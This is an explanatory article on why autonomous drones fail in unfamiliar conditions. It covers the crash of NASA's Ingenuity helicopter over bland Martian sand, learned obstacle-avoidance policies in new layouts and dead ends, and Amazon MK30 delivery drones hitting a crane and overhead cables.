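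Fog and glass remain difficult for infrared light. In *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots*, Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial depth camera with a similar infrared projector, and it failed on both. That camera measures distance by comparing two images, while AsterNav uses blur, but AsterNav's dots would also scatter in fog and pass through glass. Their own drone used ultrasound and succeeded in 18 of 20 flights in dense fog and 17 of 22 among sheets of transparent film. Its sensing range was only about 1.7 metres, and it struggled to detect thin branches.

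Lv and colleagues used scenes with fixed obstacles, as did Singh and colleagues, so their results don't show how either drone would respond to a person or another aircraft crossing its path. The drones' position estimates also limit where they can fly. Lv and colleagues' drone depends on satellite navigation, which is of little use inside a collapsed building. Singh and colleagues consider better lighting for their drone's position sensor critical before large-scale tests in the dark.

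## The crash of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity over bare sand

AsterNav drifted when its downward-facing camera could not track the ground properly. A similar problem probably destroyed Ingenuity, the small NASA helicopter that in April 2021 became the first aircraft to fly on another planet. NASA had planned up to five test flights over 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 in almost three years. All four of its rotor blades broke on the last flight, on 18 January 2024.

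Engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter, investigated the crash with the company AeroVironment and concluded that the sand below was most likely too featureless for the navigation system to track. That system used hand-written geometry and no neural network, so the crash suggests that vision systems without machine learning can also fail outside the conditions they were prepared for.

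### How Ingenuity measured its speed

Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could steer Ingenuity from Earth, and Mars has no satellite positioning. Ingenuity instead navigated with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a laser that measured the distance to the ground, and a greyscale camera that pointed straight down and took 30 images a second (Grip, Lam and colleagues, *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*).

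The software combined these in a form of visual-inertial odometry. It divided a base image into nine tiles and searched each for corner-like points, where a pixel's brightness differs strongly from that of an arc of pixels around it. It kept the 28 points with the most contrast in each tile, or up to 252 in all, and stored a small square of pixels around each as a template. It then looked for the best match for each template in later images. As it lost templates, it started again with a new base image.

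To convert a template's shift in the image into metres, the software also needed the distance to that patch of ground. It assumed all the patches lay on a single plane of known slope and used the laser to measure the distance to that plane. A Kalman filter then compared each patch's position in the image with the position predicted from the IMU readings, and corrected the estimated speed, position and tilt.

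The flat-ground assumption saved a lot of computation because the software did not have to estimate a separate distance for every point. It also worked while the helicopter hovered, whereas many other methods need the camera to move. And it helped the software remove bad matches by discarding points whose movement did not fit a plane. Stechschulte (2021), in *How Ingenuity Helicopter performs state estimation and localization*, gives the example of points on the helicopter's own shadow, which travels with it.

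The disadvantage was lower accuracy over uneven ground. Suppose Ingenuity is flying at 2 metres per second and the laser measures 10 metres to the ground directly below, but most of the tracked points are on a ridge 2 metres high. Those points are only 8 metres away, so they cross the image as fast as points 10 metres away would at 2.5 metres per second. The software overestimates the speed by a quarter. Grip and colleagues therefore planned flights over ground whose height varied by only about a tenth of the flying height.

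NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* explains that over hills, these errors made the software calculate that the helicopter was veering when it wasn't, and the helicopter then veered to compensate. In late 2022 the team installed an update that corrected for this with elevation maps of Jezero Crater, where Ingenuity flew, but the maps didn't help over surfaces without texture.

### Why bare sand gives no match

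A simple example is a template of three pixels with brightnesses of 100, 140 and 60, perhaps from the sunlit and shaded sides of a pebble. By the next frame, the ground has moved one pixel across the image, and the same part of the row has brightnesses of 100, 100, 140, 60 and 100. To find the shift, the software can try the template at each position, square the differences in brightness and add them up. The position with the lowest total is the best match.

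A template from bare sand, where the true brightness is 100 everywhere and camera noise changes each reading by at most one level, might be 100, 101, 100. The next frame might be 100, 101, 100, 100, 99.

| Shift tried | Total for the pebble | Total for the sand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 8,000 | 0 |
| 1 pixel (correct) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 pixels | 9,600 | 2 |

With the pebble, one match is clearly the best. On the sand, the totals are almost equal, and "no movement" is the best match only because of noise. In another pair of frames, the best match might be a movement of two pixels.

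Ingenuity's tracker, the standard Kanade–Lucas–Tomasi algorithm, used the gradient of the brightness to calculate the shift instead of trying every position. In one dimension, the first step of the calculation is

shift = Σ g · (I₁ − I₂) / Σ g²

where g is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, and I₁ and I₂ are a pixel's brightness in the first and second frames. On a perfectly uniform surface every g is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

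The software tracked only corners with enough contrast, so it would find few on bare sand. That would avoid many meaningless matches, but it would also leave little information for correcting the IMU. Sand ripples have visible crests, but a long, straight crest looks much the same all along its length, so the software could use it to detect movement across the crest but very little movement along it. JPL has not said in its published summaries whether this contributed to the crash.

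Without the camera, the software has to calculate horizontal speed by adding up accelerations, using the helicopter's estimated tilt to separate them from gravity. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so if the estimated tilt is wrong by 1 degree, the software calculates a false horizontal acceleration of 3.7 × sin 1°, or about 0.065 metres per second squared. After 12 seconds, the speed estimate is wrong by 0.78 metres per second. Since the controller holds the estimated sideways speed at zero, the helicopter actually moves sideways at 0.78 metres per second, which exceeds the maximum of 0.5 that its landing gear was designed for.

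Near the ground, the rotors could kick up dust, so the software ignored the camera and laser for the last metre of each descent. At the planned speed of 1 metre per second, the helicopter normally flew without them for about one second. On Flight 72, the trouble began about 12 seconds before the helicopter was on the ground.

### Flights 70, 71 and 72

By December 2023, Ingenuity had reached a field of steep sand ripples. Flight 70, on 22 December, crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). SpaceNews reported that Travis Brown, the helicopter's chief engineer, said at JPL's December 2024 briefing on the investigation that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on that flight, though no more than on some earlier ones.

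Flight 71 was a much clearer warning. Navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing, and Ingenuity touched down at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but appeared undamaged.

Ingenuity's standard response to a serious fault was to land at once, because a helicopter is unstable and has no safe state in the air. This had worked on Flight 53, when the software failed to match the timing of the camera images to the IMU readings and Ingenuity made what NASA's *The Long Wait* calls its first emergency landing on Mars. But landing at once is a poor response to a bad speed estimate, because the helicopter needs an accurate one to touch down gently.

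The team planned Flight 72 as a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and find out where it had landed. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the flight's timing.

| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 19 s | Ingenuity climbs to 12 metres, hovers and takes pictures |
| 19 s | It begins to descend |
| About 20 s | The navigation system cannot find enough features to track |
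| By 32 s | Ingenuity is on the ground and has stopped transmitting |

If it was descending at the planned speed, Ingenuity was still about 11 metres up when it ran short of features.

JPL's *Ingenuity's Hard Landing* (2024) describes how the flight most likely ended. The helicopter came down at high horizontal speed and struck the slope of a sand ripple, which made it pitch and roll abruptly. This overloaded the fast-spinning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root. The motors drew too much power, and the radio link failed. The team restored contact the next day, but the images that showed the damage arrived only six days after the flight.

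### How certain the investigators are

Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot and lead author on the design paper, told JPL that several scenarios fitted the data. The one "we believe is most likely", he said, was that the sand had too little texture to give the navigation system the information it needed. At the briefing, he was firmer that the root cause was poor navigation over bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes". The slopes could have made the speed estimate worse and the landing rougher.

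The shortage of features is the best-supported step because it appears in the data Ingenuity sent during the flight. The high horizontal speed is inferred from signs that the helicopter bounced and threw sand away from its landing gear, and JPL's summaries give no figure for it.

The team is less sure how the blades broke. Project officials at first thought the blades had hit the ground. The investigators rejected this because all four had similar damage at a weak point, which suggests that they broke under similar bending loads. But Grip also said fatigue, or unnoticed damage from Flight 71, might have made the blades break just before touchdown. If damage from Flight 71 was the cause, bad navigation was still ultimately to blame, because it had also caused that flight's hard landing. If the cause was ordinary fatigue, the sand may have mattered less. *After accident on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity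 helicopter could live on* (2024) reports Grip's warning that the conclusion "does not mean that we've been able to figure out everything about the flight".

JPL said in December 2024 that NASA would publish a full technical report within weeks. By late 2026, the report did not seem to be public. A record of the tracked features and the filter's uncertainty would help show whether missing or false matches caused the error in the speed estimate.

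### Designed assumptions and training data

Ingenuity's software had no training distribution, but its engineers' assumptions limited it in a similar way. While the helicopter was still on its way to Mars, Brockers, Delaune and colleagues wrote in *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft* that it could fly only over "benign, flat and level terrain".

Engineers also knew that Martian sand was a problem for camera-based navigation. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes parts of Meridiani Planum, where the rover Opportunity drove, that had almost no usable texture nearby. It proposes pointing a rover's camera towards rockier ground, but Ingenuity's navigation camera could not turn.

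Testing did not show how badly the helicopter would land on such ground. Grip and colleagues simulated 247 flights with random variations in the wind, the sensors, and the shape and texture of the ground, and every landing was well within the limits. They also tested the navigation system outdoors on another drone and found that it degraded "gracefully and predictably" when they pushed it beyond normal conditions. The main effect was a less accurate position estimate, which matters less for a helicopter's stability than an accurate speed estimate. Over the ripples, the speed estimate seems to have failed as well. Like domain randomisation, the simulations could test only the kinds of variation that their designers had included.

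The crash shows that hand-designed systems, like learned ones, can fail outside the expected conditions. One example is not enough to establish which kind fails more often. Ingenuity also flew well beyond its original design for a long time, including over terrain much rougher than its engineers had anticipated.

Hand-written assumptions have the advantage that engineers can state them and check them one at a time. JPL's staff could see from a photograph of the ripples that the system was not designed for such ground. When hills caused errors, they could correct the flat-ground assumption without changing how the software detected corners. With Swift, by contrast, the published evidence doesn't show which part failed in bright light.

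The team knew these limits, but Ingenuity still flew outside them. The team looked for smooth, flat places to land, which it called "lily pads", and tried to plan routes over the smoothest ground because large changes in height disturbed the laser. The camera, however, needed pebbles or other texture, so bare sand could be smooth enough for landing but too smooth for navigation. Ingenuity also had to stay ahead of the rover Perseverance, which relayed its data, without blocking the rover's path. This often left it only a narrow strip of terrain to use.

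A human pilot might have had trouble too, since pilots on Earth can misjudge their movement over fresh snow or calm water for much the same reason. But a pilot who could look ahead would probably have used distant sand ripples or the crater rim as a reference. Ingenuity carried a forward-looking colour camera, but its navigation software did not use it.

### Later Mars helicopters

The investigation recommended navigation systems that can handle terrain with few features, and more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) proposes a method that does not assume flat ground. It is meant for the Mars Science Helicopter, a concept for a larger aircraft that would explore cliffs, craters and steep slopes. The method could reduce errors over steep ripples, but the camera would still need visible features to track.

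Learned vision is another possibility. *MARTIAN* (2026) presents software that turns orbital images and maps into simulated aerial views for training navigation networks. A network might recognise larger or fainter patterns than Ingenuity's corner detector could. But it would need training on bland sand and varied light, particularly if it had to match its camera images to an orbital map photographed at a different time of day.

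NASA plans to launch three new helicopters in late 2028 on its SkyFall mission. According to NASA's *SkyFall*, they will use or adapt Ingenuity's flight software and autonomous navigation. NASA has not chosen a landing site but is looking for flat, low areas with few obstacles, which suit a landing but may have little texture. In the mission overview, NASA does not explain how the navigation will cope with such ground. NASA expects each helicopter to fly 1 to 2 kilometres in about two and a half minutes, averaging roughly 10 metres per second. At that speed, crossing 300 metres of bare sand would take 30 seconds, more than twice as long as Ingenuity's last descent.

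## Learned obstacle avoidance in layouts absent from training

Ingenuity's camera gave its software too little information about the ground, but a drone can measure every obstacle in view correctly and still crash or get stuck because the arrangement of the obstacles is new to it. The best evidence comes from drones that steer by depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a brightness. Most effects of light disappear from these images, so a failure in a new layout probably has more to do with geometry than with light.

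Some of these policies succeeded in almost every flight through familiar scenes but did much worse in unfamiliar ones. Scores on familiar scenes also poorly predicted which policy would perform best in new ones. Dead ends caused a separate problem, because escaping one means flying away from the goal for a while.

### Equal on familiar scenes, unequal on new ones

*ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, October 2026) compares policies that receive a depth image from one forward-facing camera, the drone's velocity and orientation, and a command pointing straight at the goal. The command does not account for obstacles, so the policy must use the depth images to steer around them.

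Their baseline used a training method that Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. It penalised flying towards a nearby obstacle but not flying fast alongside one. ClearNav adds a cost for any speed near an obstacle:

cost = v · e^(−2(d − δ)) when d is greater than δ, and v otherwise

Here v is the drone's speed, d its distance from the nearest obstacle and δ a safety margin. At 4 metres per second, the penalty is 4 at the edge of the margin, 0.54 one metre beyond it and 0.07 two metres beyond it. ClearNav also penalises sideways flight and rewards the drone for turning its camera towards the next part of the route. Azad and colleagues blame most collisions on drones moving in directions their cameras do not cover. They also trained ClearNav with commanded speeds of 0.5 to 10 metres per second, compared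 with 1 to 5 for the baseline.

The test suite had 18 simulated scenarios, with 5 to 80 obstacles around the goal in arenas 10 to 25 metres across. In each scenario, each policy flew 128 episodes, eight in each of 16 scenes. The episodes were paired, so both policies faced the same starting points, goals and obstacles.

| Test | Policy compared with the baseline | Success: baseline / other | Collisions: baseline / other |
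|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | Speed cost only | about 99% / 99% | about 1% / 1% |
| 4 new scenarios, same commanded speeds | Speed cost only | 90.6% / 97.2% | 8.4% / 2.6% |
| All 18 new scenarios | Full ClearNav | 90.3% / 97.1% | 8.2% / 2.9% |

ClearNav had a higher success rate than the baseline in 17 scenarios and tied with it in the one with five obstacles, where both policies always succeeded. It also averaged 3.39 metres per second, against the baseline's 2.24. Its worst result was in a tight cluster of 50 obstacles, where it collided slightly more often than the baseline.

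Azad and colleagues did not report how the full ClearNav policy scored in familiar scenes. A policy with only the new speed cost tied with the baseline there at 99 per cent, but crashed less than a third as often as the baseline in four new scenarios.

One reason is that a score of 99 per cent leaves almost no room for improvement. Each check used 80 flights, in which either policy would crash less than once on average. The scenes may also have been too easy. They came from the first stage of training, which Azad and colleagues describe as an empty walled arena. A penalty for speeding near obstacles would rarely matter there. A test in the cluttered scenes of the second stage might have shown a difference between the two policies.

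Azad and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance in training may explain some of the gap. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that models trained by the same procedure can score equally well on familiar data and still behave very differently in use.

Tests in familiar scenes can also rank policies in the wrong order. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) trained four policies in a simulated room with five box-like obstacles, varying only the obstacle placement. They tested each policy in 200 flights per setting.

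| Obstacle positions in training | Success in its own training setting | Success among ten randomly placed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5% | 54.5% |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.5% | 55.5% |
| New positions each flight, evenly spread | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| New positions each flight, fully random | 88.0% | 67.0% |

The fixed-layout policy had the best score in its own setting but the worst among the ten boxes. On a real drone, each of the four policies completed three out of three flights through a corridor much like the simulated room. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, the fixed-layout policy failed all three flights, while the others completed all of theirs. Three flights per policy is a small sample, but the contrast is stark. Success in one new layout doesn't guarantee success in another, since the policy trained on five layouts handled the L-shaped corridor but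 did almost as badly as the fixed-layout policy among the ten boxes.

The shape of obstacles may matter as well as their position. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a drone that steered by simplified images from an event camera. It reached its goal in all five flights in one arena, and in five of six flights and four of six flights in two others. It did well on courses made up mostly of poles, but succeeded less often when there were plants, screens and block towers. The flights alone are too few to establish this, but simulation showed a similar pattern.

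Hand-tuned software can be more sensitive to a new layout than learned software. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a simple controller flew a simulated drone straight at the goal while a safety filter steered it around obstacles. When the obstacles changed in scale, the success rates of two learned filters fell by one or two percentage points, to 90.5 and 88.5 per cent. The success rate of a conventional filter with fixed settings fell to 45 per cent, although an engineer could probably have retuned it.

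### Why a C-shaped wall traps a drone

In a hypothetical layout, a wall is C-shaped when seen from above, with a back 4 metres long, two arms of the same length and an opening to the west. A drone hovers in the middle, 2 metres from the back wall. Its goal is 6 metres to the east, beyond that wall.

Suppose the drone follows a simple rule in which the goal pulls it east with a strength of 1, and the back wall pushes it west with a strength of 0.5 divided by the wall's distance from the drone in metres. At 2 metres the push is 0.25, so the drone moves east. At half a metre the push is 1, which cancels the pull, and the drone stops. The two arms push equally from either side and keep it in the middle.

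The drone is now 4.5 metres from the goal, and every small movement it could safely make takes it further away or brings it back to the same spot. This is a local minimum, a position better than all its neighbours but not the goal. The shortest safe way out is about 14 metres long and leads back through the opening and around one arm. Along this route, the straight-line distance to the goal nearly doubles before it starts to fall.

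*Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (2024) describes the same cancellation in a planner that adds up many simple rules. The planner did surprisingly well in cluttered 3D maps but got stuck wherever the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacles balanced. A 2014 survey, *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments*, concluded that purely reactive methods seem unable to guarantee avoiding such traps.

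A neural network can get stuck in the same way if training rewards it mainly for getting closer to the goal. Lee and colleagues therefore used a map of travel times during training. In the C-shaped wall, such a map would direct the drone west first, because the shortest route begins there. The trained network has no map and must use depth images to decide when to detour. It succeeded in 86 per cent of 1,350 simulated flights across 11 unfamiliar environments, but it did poorly in a mine with maze-like corridors. A version trained without the map often ran out of time in concave spaces.

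In real flights, Lee and colleagues flew their drone outdoors 20 times, covering 589 metres without a collision. Azad and colleagues' version of the policy hit or grazed the nets around their flying area, while ClearNav got through the same course. They tested only one course and do not say how many flights each policy made, so their comparison is weak evidence about how often either policy would crash.

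In *Local-Minimum Escaper*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned planner on ground robots, and it got stuck in all four real layouts they built. When they added a short program that set temporary goals near the edge of whatever blocked the way, the same planner escaped from all four without retraining. The planner could already steer around the obstacles and had a laser scanner covering all directions, but nothing had made it head away from the final goal. On 100 difficult simulated maps, the added program raised the planner's success rate from 71 to 86 per cent.

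### How AirDreamer got a real drone out

In *AirDreamer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught a drone to escape without a hand-written program of this kind. They used a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the drone's actions. The model compresses each depth image and the drone's motion into an internal state that also retains some information from earlier images. It uses this state and the chosen action to predict the next state, the reward and whether the flight will end.

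The policy learned by practising inside these predictions. Images decoded from them stayed sharp for 20 steps, or one second of flight, which is far too short to escape a dead end. A second network, the critic, therefore estimates how much reward will follow after the prediction stops. Once some practice flights have reached the goal, the critic learns to assign high values to positions that lead out of the dead end, then to the positions that lead to those.

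AirDreamer's reward makes a detour worthwhile. The policy earns 10 points for each metre it gets closer to the goal, loses 10 for each metre it moves away, and gets 100 for arriving. Backing 4 metres out of the C-shaped wall loses about 40 points, but the drone regains them on the way round and then collects the 100. Over the next second alone, backing out only loses points. Liu and colleagues gave no reward for pointing the camera in a particular direction, but the policy still learned to turn the drone to look for a way out.

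The real drone flew through six layouts: a 5-metre wall, a gap 1 metre wide, a U-shaped obstacle, a C-shaped one, and an artificial forest in both directions. Liu and colleagues report three trials of each, all successful, with average speeds of 1.0 to 1.1 metres per second and a top speed of 1.8. Training had included U-shaped obstacles but no C-shaped ones. In the C-shaped test, the drone started inside the cavity, 6 metres from its goal, and flew 21.3 metres to reach it. It turned to find the opening, flew away from the goal for 3 metres and sped up once it was out.

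These flights show that the method can work on a real drone, but not how reliably. The drone used lidar to locate itself, though not to detect obstacles, so its position estimates were probably better than a camera would provide. In 150 simulated flights each over five hard maps, AirDreamer succeeded 89 times (59.3 per cent) and the policy of Lee and colleagues 81 times (54.0 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

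Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) independently tested AirDreamer in *ScanDreamer*. They retrained it three times on their own simulated scenes and flew each copy through 1,560 new ones. The copies escaped from a C-shaped cavity in only 17 to 27 of 50 attempts. They had about a third as much training as the original, but more than doubling that training raised their overall success rate only from 59.6 to 63.0 per cent.

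Of the 527 flights that ran out of time, 482 ended with the drone circling or shuttling over ground it had already covered, which suggests that it had forgotten the walls behind it. Of the 1,348 collisions, 956 happened while the drone was moving more than 30 degrees away from where its camera pointed, which supports ClearNav's explanation for crashes.

ScanDreamer therefore builds a map as it flies and keeps every wall it finds on it. It measures the distance to the goal around those walls, so when a newly seen wall closes a route, the drone turns towards another opening. It also penalises flying in directions the camera isn't facing. ScanDreamer succeeded in 96.3 per cent of flights and escaped from the C-shaped cavity in at least 49 of 50 attempts. But all the flights were in simulation, and errors in a real drone's position estimate would put walls in the wrong places on its map.

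A person steering from the same camera would probably look around, remember that the back wall was closed and leave, although none of these teams tested this. A drone that circles inside the cavity needs software that keeps a record of the walls. Better images would help little, because the camera has already measured the walls correctly.

### A drone nearly ten times heavier

The outdoor study *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, changed the aircraft as well as the layout. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a policy in simulation on a drone weighing 0.752 kilograms, varying its mass by only 10 per cent. They then used the policy to fly a commercial drone that weighed over 7 kilograms with its equipment. The policy could control the heavier drone because it outputs only forward, vertical and turning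 speeds, which the drone's own controller converts into motor commands.

The obstacles were pillars in three arrangements, set up in a field and a courtyard. The drone made 18 flights using visual-inertial odometry and six using satellite positioning. It averaged about 2.6 metres per second and hit nothing. This is good evidence that the policy can handle a heavier aircraft, but a drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete 24 in a row about 8 per cent of the time.

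The researchers counted a flight as successful if the drone's own positioning system put it within 1 metre of the goal, and all 24 flights met this criterion. But tape measurements showed that the drone stopped an average of 2.27 metres from the goal in the 18 flights that used odometry, compared with 0.81 metres in those that used satellite positioning. The odometry had drifted by up to 3 metres. This state estimation error caused the drone to miss its goals, but the policy still avoided the pillars because the depth camera measured their positions relative to the drone.

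The team also modified the layouts. In one, they hid a pillar behind another on the drone's expected path, and in another, they narrowed a gap from 6 metres to 3 to see whether the drone would avoid it. They published flight paths for these tests but no success rates.

In simulation, the policy succeeded in 989 of 1,000 flights when its maximum speed was 3 metres per second, but in only 780 when it was 7 metres per second. The researchers say the policy could not easily backtrack from a dead end or a very dense area, and suggest giving it a better memory. None of the real layouts seems to have included a dead end.

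The drone calculated depth from two camera images, and the researchers found that variable lighting still made the distances noisier, especially around the edges of objects. They had randomly blurred the depth images during training to imitate this noise.

### What a depth image leaves out

A depth image may fail to distinguish an obstacle from empty space. Liu and colleagues replaced every reading below 0.6 metres or above 6 metres with 6 metres, so a wall 0.4 metres away gives the same value as open air. Their images are also only 80 pixels wide, so at 6 metres each pixel covers about 14 centimetres, far more than the thickness of an overhead cable.

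Even a perfect depth image gives only the shape and position of surfaces, so a parked van looks the same whether or not it is about to pull out. A policy with some memory can compare successive images to detect movement that has already begun, but it has little basis for expecting a person at the kerb to step forward.

Azad and colleagues tested ClearNav and its baseline with moving obstacles, which were absent from both systems' training. Across 11 scenarios, ClearNav succeeded in 73.9 per cent of flights and the baseline in 64.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. They also tested the policy with only the speed cost against obstacles crossing at different speeds. Its success rate fell from 96 per cent at 1 metre per second to 33 per cent at 5, and the baseline's fell from 83 to 38. Slowing down is sensible near a wall but may be the wrong response to an obstacle approaching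 at 5 metres per second.

Some policies do better, at least with slow obstacles. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that trained only among fixed obstacles and then avoided one moving at 0.5 metres per second in all ten real flights. In simulations with many moving obstacles, it succeeded in 64 of 100 flights. *TransNav* (2026) reports that a drone got around an obstacle that a person kept moving into its path, and the researchers also threw boxes to disturb it. A drone can therefore avoid some moving obstacles without identifying them.

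A drone that recognises objects can anticipate hazards before anything moves. *RA-Nav* (2026) labels the objects in a lidar scan and uses the labels to mark risky places, such as a corner from which a person might emerge. In two test scenes, a conventional planner succeeded in 25 and 20 per cent of flights. Planning routes around the risky places raised this to 70 and 75 per cent, and adding a component for avoiding moving obstacles raised it to 100 and 95 per cent. The extra caution made the flights longer, from 3.5 to 6.1 seconds in the first scene.

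## Amazon delivery drones that hit a crane and overhead cables

On the morning of 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Seven weeks later another Amazon drone hit a cable behind a house in Texas, and in November 2026 another hit a cable in Michigan. The research drones that steered by depth images had to find every obstacle with their own sensors. A delivery drone also relies on maps, planned routes and people who inspect the area, so an error in any of these may lead to a collision.

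All four drones were MK30s. The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, then cruises on wings at up to 73 miles per hour (33 metres per second), according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. It carries up to 2.3 kilograms. It weighs just under 36 kilograms empty, and a pilot monitors it remotely, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*.

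### Two drones and one crane

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, keeps a separate record for each drone. NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* reproduces record WPR26LA001, and NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) reproduces WPR26LA002. The sequence below comes from both records.

| Local time | Event |
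|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site 2 kilometres from Amazon's drone base |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the base |
| 09:49:03 | Its data end at a height of about 61 metres, 46 metres west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
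| 09:58:04 | It starts to drop from about 61 metres |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at a height of about 18 metres, 49 metres east of the crane |

Nobody was hurt, although one drone's battery caught fire on the ground. The records list daylight, calm wind and visibility of 10 miles, so darkness and haze did not cause the collisions. Direct glare is also an unlikely cause. Both drones were flying east in the morning, but the sun was about 40 degrees up and well to the right of their course.

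The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 60 metres and that the drones hit it at 46 to 50 metres. The flight data showed the first drone at about 61 metres shortly before impact, roughly level with the boom's tip. The NTSB has not explained the difference. The operator may have misjudged the height from the ground, or the drone may have descended after its data ended.

FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the second drone began to drop before or after it hit the crane. The positions suggest that it dropped afterwards, because it was flying east and contact ended on the far side of the crane. The timing also fits, because the first drone's data ended 99 seconds after it left the base, and the second drone began to drop exactly 99 seconds after it left.

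The second drone took off seven minutes after data from the first one ended. The records do not show whether Amazon's staff knew by then that they had lost a drone, or whether any rule required them to stop other flights. Halting departures on that route as soon as a drone disappeared could have prevented the second collision without any improvement in the drone's vision. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to "a systemic problem".

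### What the cameras were supposed to do

Amazon finished an internal review within a day. Its spokesperson Terrence Clark said the company was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" (FOX Business, *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*). Amazon paused its Arizona flights on the Thursday and planned to resume them the next day. It also introduced "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes.

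This answer is surprising because Amazon advertises its drone's ability to avoid obstacles. According to Head Topics' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Michigan garage after dropping off shampoo*, Amazon describes the MK30's perception system as among the best of its kind and says it can steer around clotheslines and trampolines missing from satellite images. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) points out the mismatch between a drone built to avoid obstacles automatically and a remedy that consists of people looking more carefully. It concludes that either the drone's autonomous systems failed or the preflight planning did not account for the crane.

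Amazon's statement could still be accurate in a narrow sense. Clotheslines and trampolines are hazards during delivery, when the drone is flying low and slowly. For cruise flight, Amazon may have relied on its crews to check the airspace, and may not have designed the cameras to steer the drones around fixed objects. The drones would then have worked as designed, and the procedure would be at fault. The MK30 has "detect and avoid" technology, according to a document on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) website (FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025)). In aviation that phrase usually refers to avoiding other aircraft, so it does not show whether the drone should have avoided a crane.

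If the software was supposed to act on obstacles in cruise, Amazon's statement is much harder to accept. In that case, either the cameras did not record the boom clearly or the software failed to respond to it, and this failure happened twice. The NTSB's records do not cover what the cameras recorded, what the software detected or what Amazon had designed it to do.

A boom should be large enough for a camera to detect in time. Consider an illustrative camera, not the MK30's own, with 640 pixels across a 90-degree view. Near the centre of the image, an object of width w at distance Z covers

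pixels = 320 × w / Z

where 320 is half the image width divided by the tangent of 45 degrees. A boom 1 metre wide covers 3.2 pixels at 100 metres. At its top speed, an MK30 would take three seconds to fly that far. A steady sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared would move it 13.5 metres in that time, enough to miss the boom. The top of the crane may have been harder to detect, because the crane had a 20-metre lattice extension, an open framework that is mostly gaps.

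It is much clearer why the inspection failed. The crane went up after the morning scan, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Crews normally scanned again at about midday, so an obstacle put up just after the 06:58 scan could stand for five hours before anyone checked. If cranes went up at random times between those scans, they would go unnoticed for an average of two and a half hours. Hourly scans would cut that average to half an hour, but these drones hit the crane within nine minutes of each other.

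A person who noticed the large crane parked at the building site might also have guessed that it would go up that morning. It had been there for almost an hour and a half, presumably still folded, when the crews did their scan. The records do not show whether the crews could see it from the rooftops, but a check for obstructions already in the air could miss a folded crane, even one in plain view.

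In August 2026 the NTSB still labeled its record of the first collision a factual report, and the record gave no probable cause. A final report did not seem to be public by late 2026.

### Cables behind houses in Waco and Huntington Woods

On 18 November 2025, at about 12:45 pm, an MK30 drone caught what Amazon called a thin, overhead internet cable after finishing a delivery in Waco, Texas, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). Amazon had started deliveries there only that month. The Straits Times' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* describes a video in which the drone rises from the yard and tangles one of its six propellers in the line. The motors then shut down and the drone came down under control.

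Amazon calls this a "safe contingent landing". When an MK30 meets an unexpected obstacle or several of its systems fail, it is meant to scan for a clear place and land there. The landing limited the damage in Waco, where nobody was hurt. But the drone landed after its propeller had caught the cable, so the landing is not evidence that the drone detected the cable before hitting it.

Amazon reported the incident to the FAA, which opened an inquiry. The NTSB declined to investigate and classified it as a "non-action event". The FAA does not seem to have published any findings.

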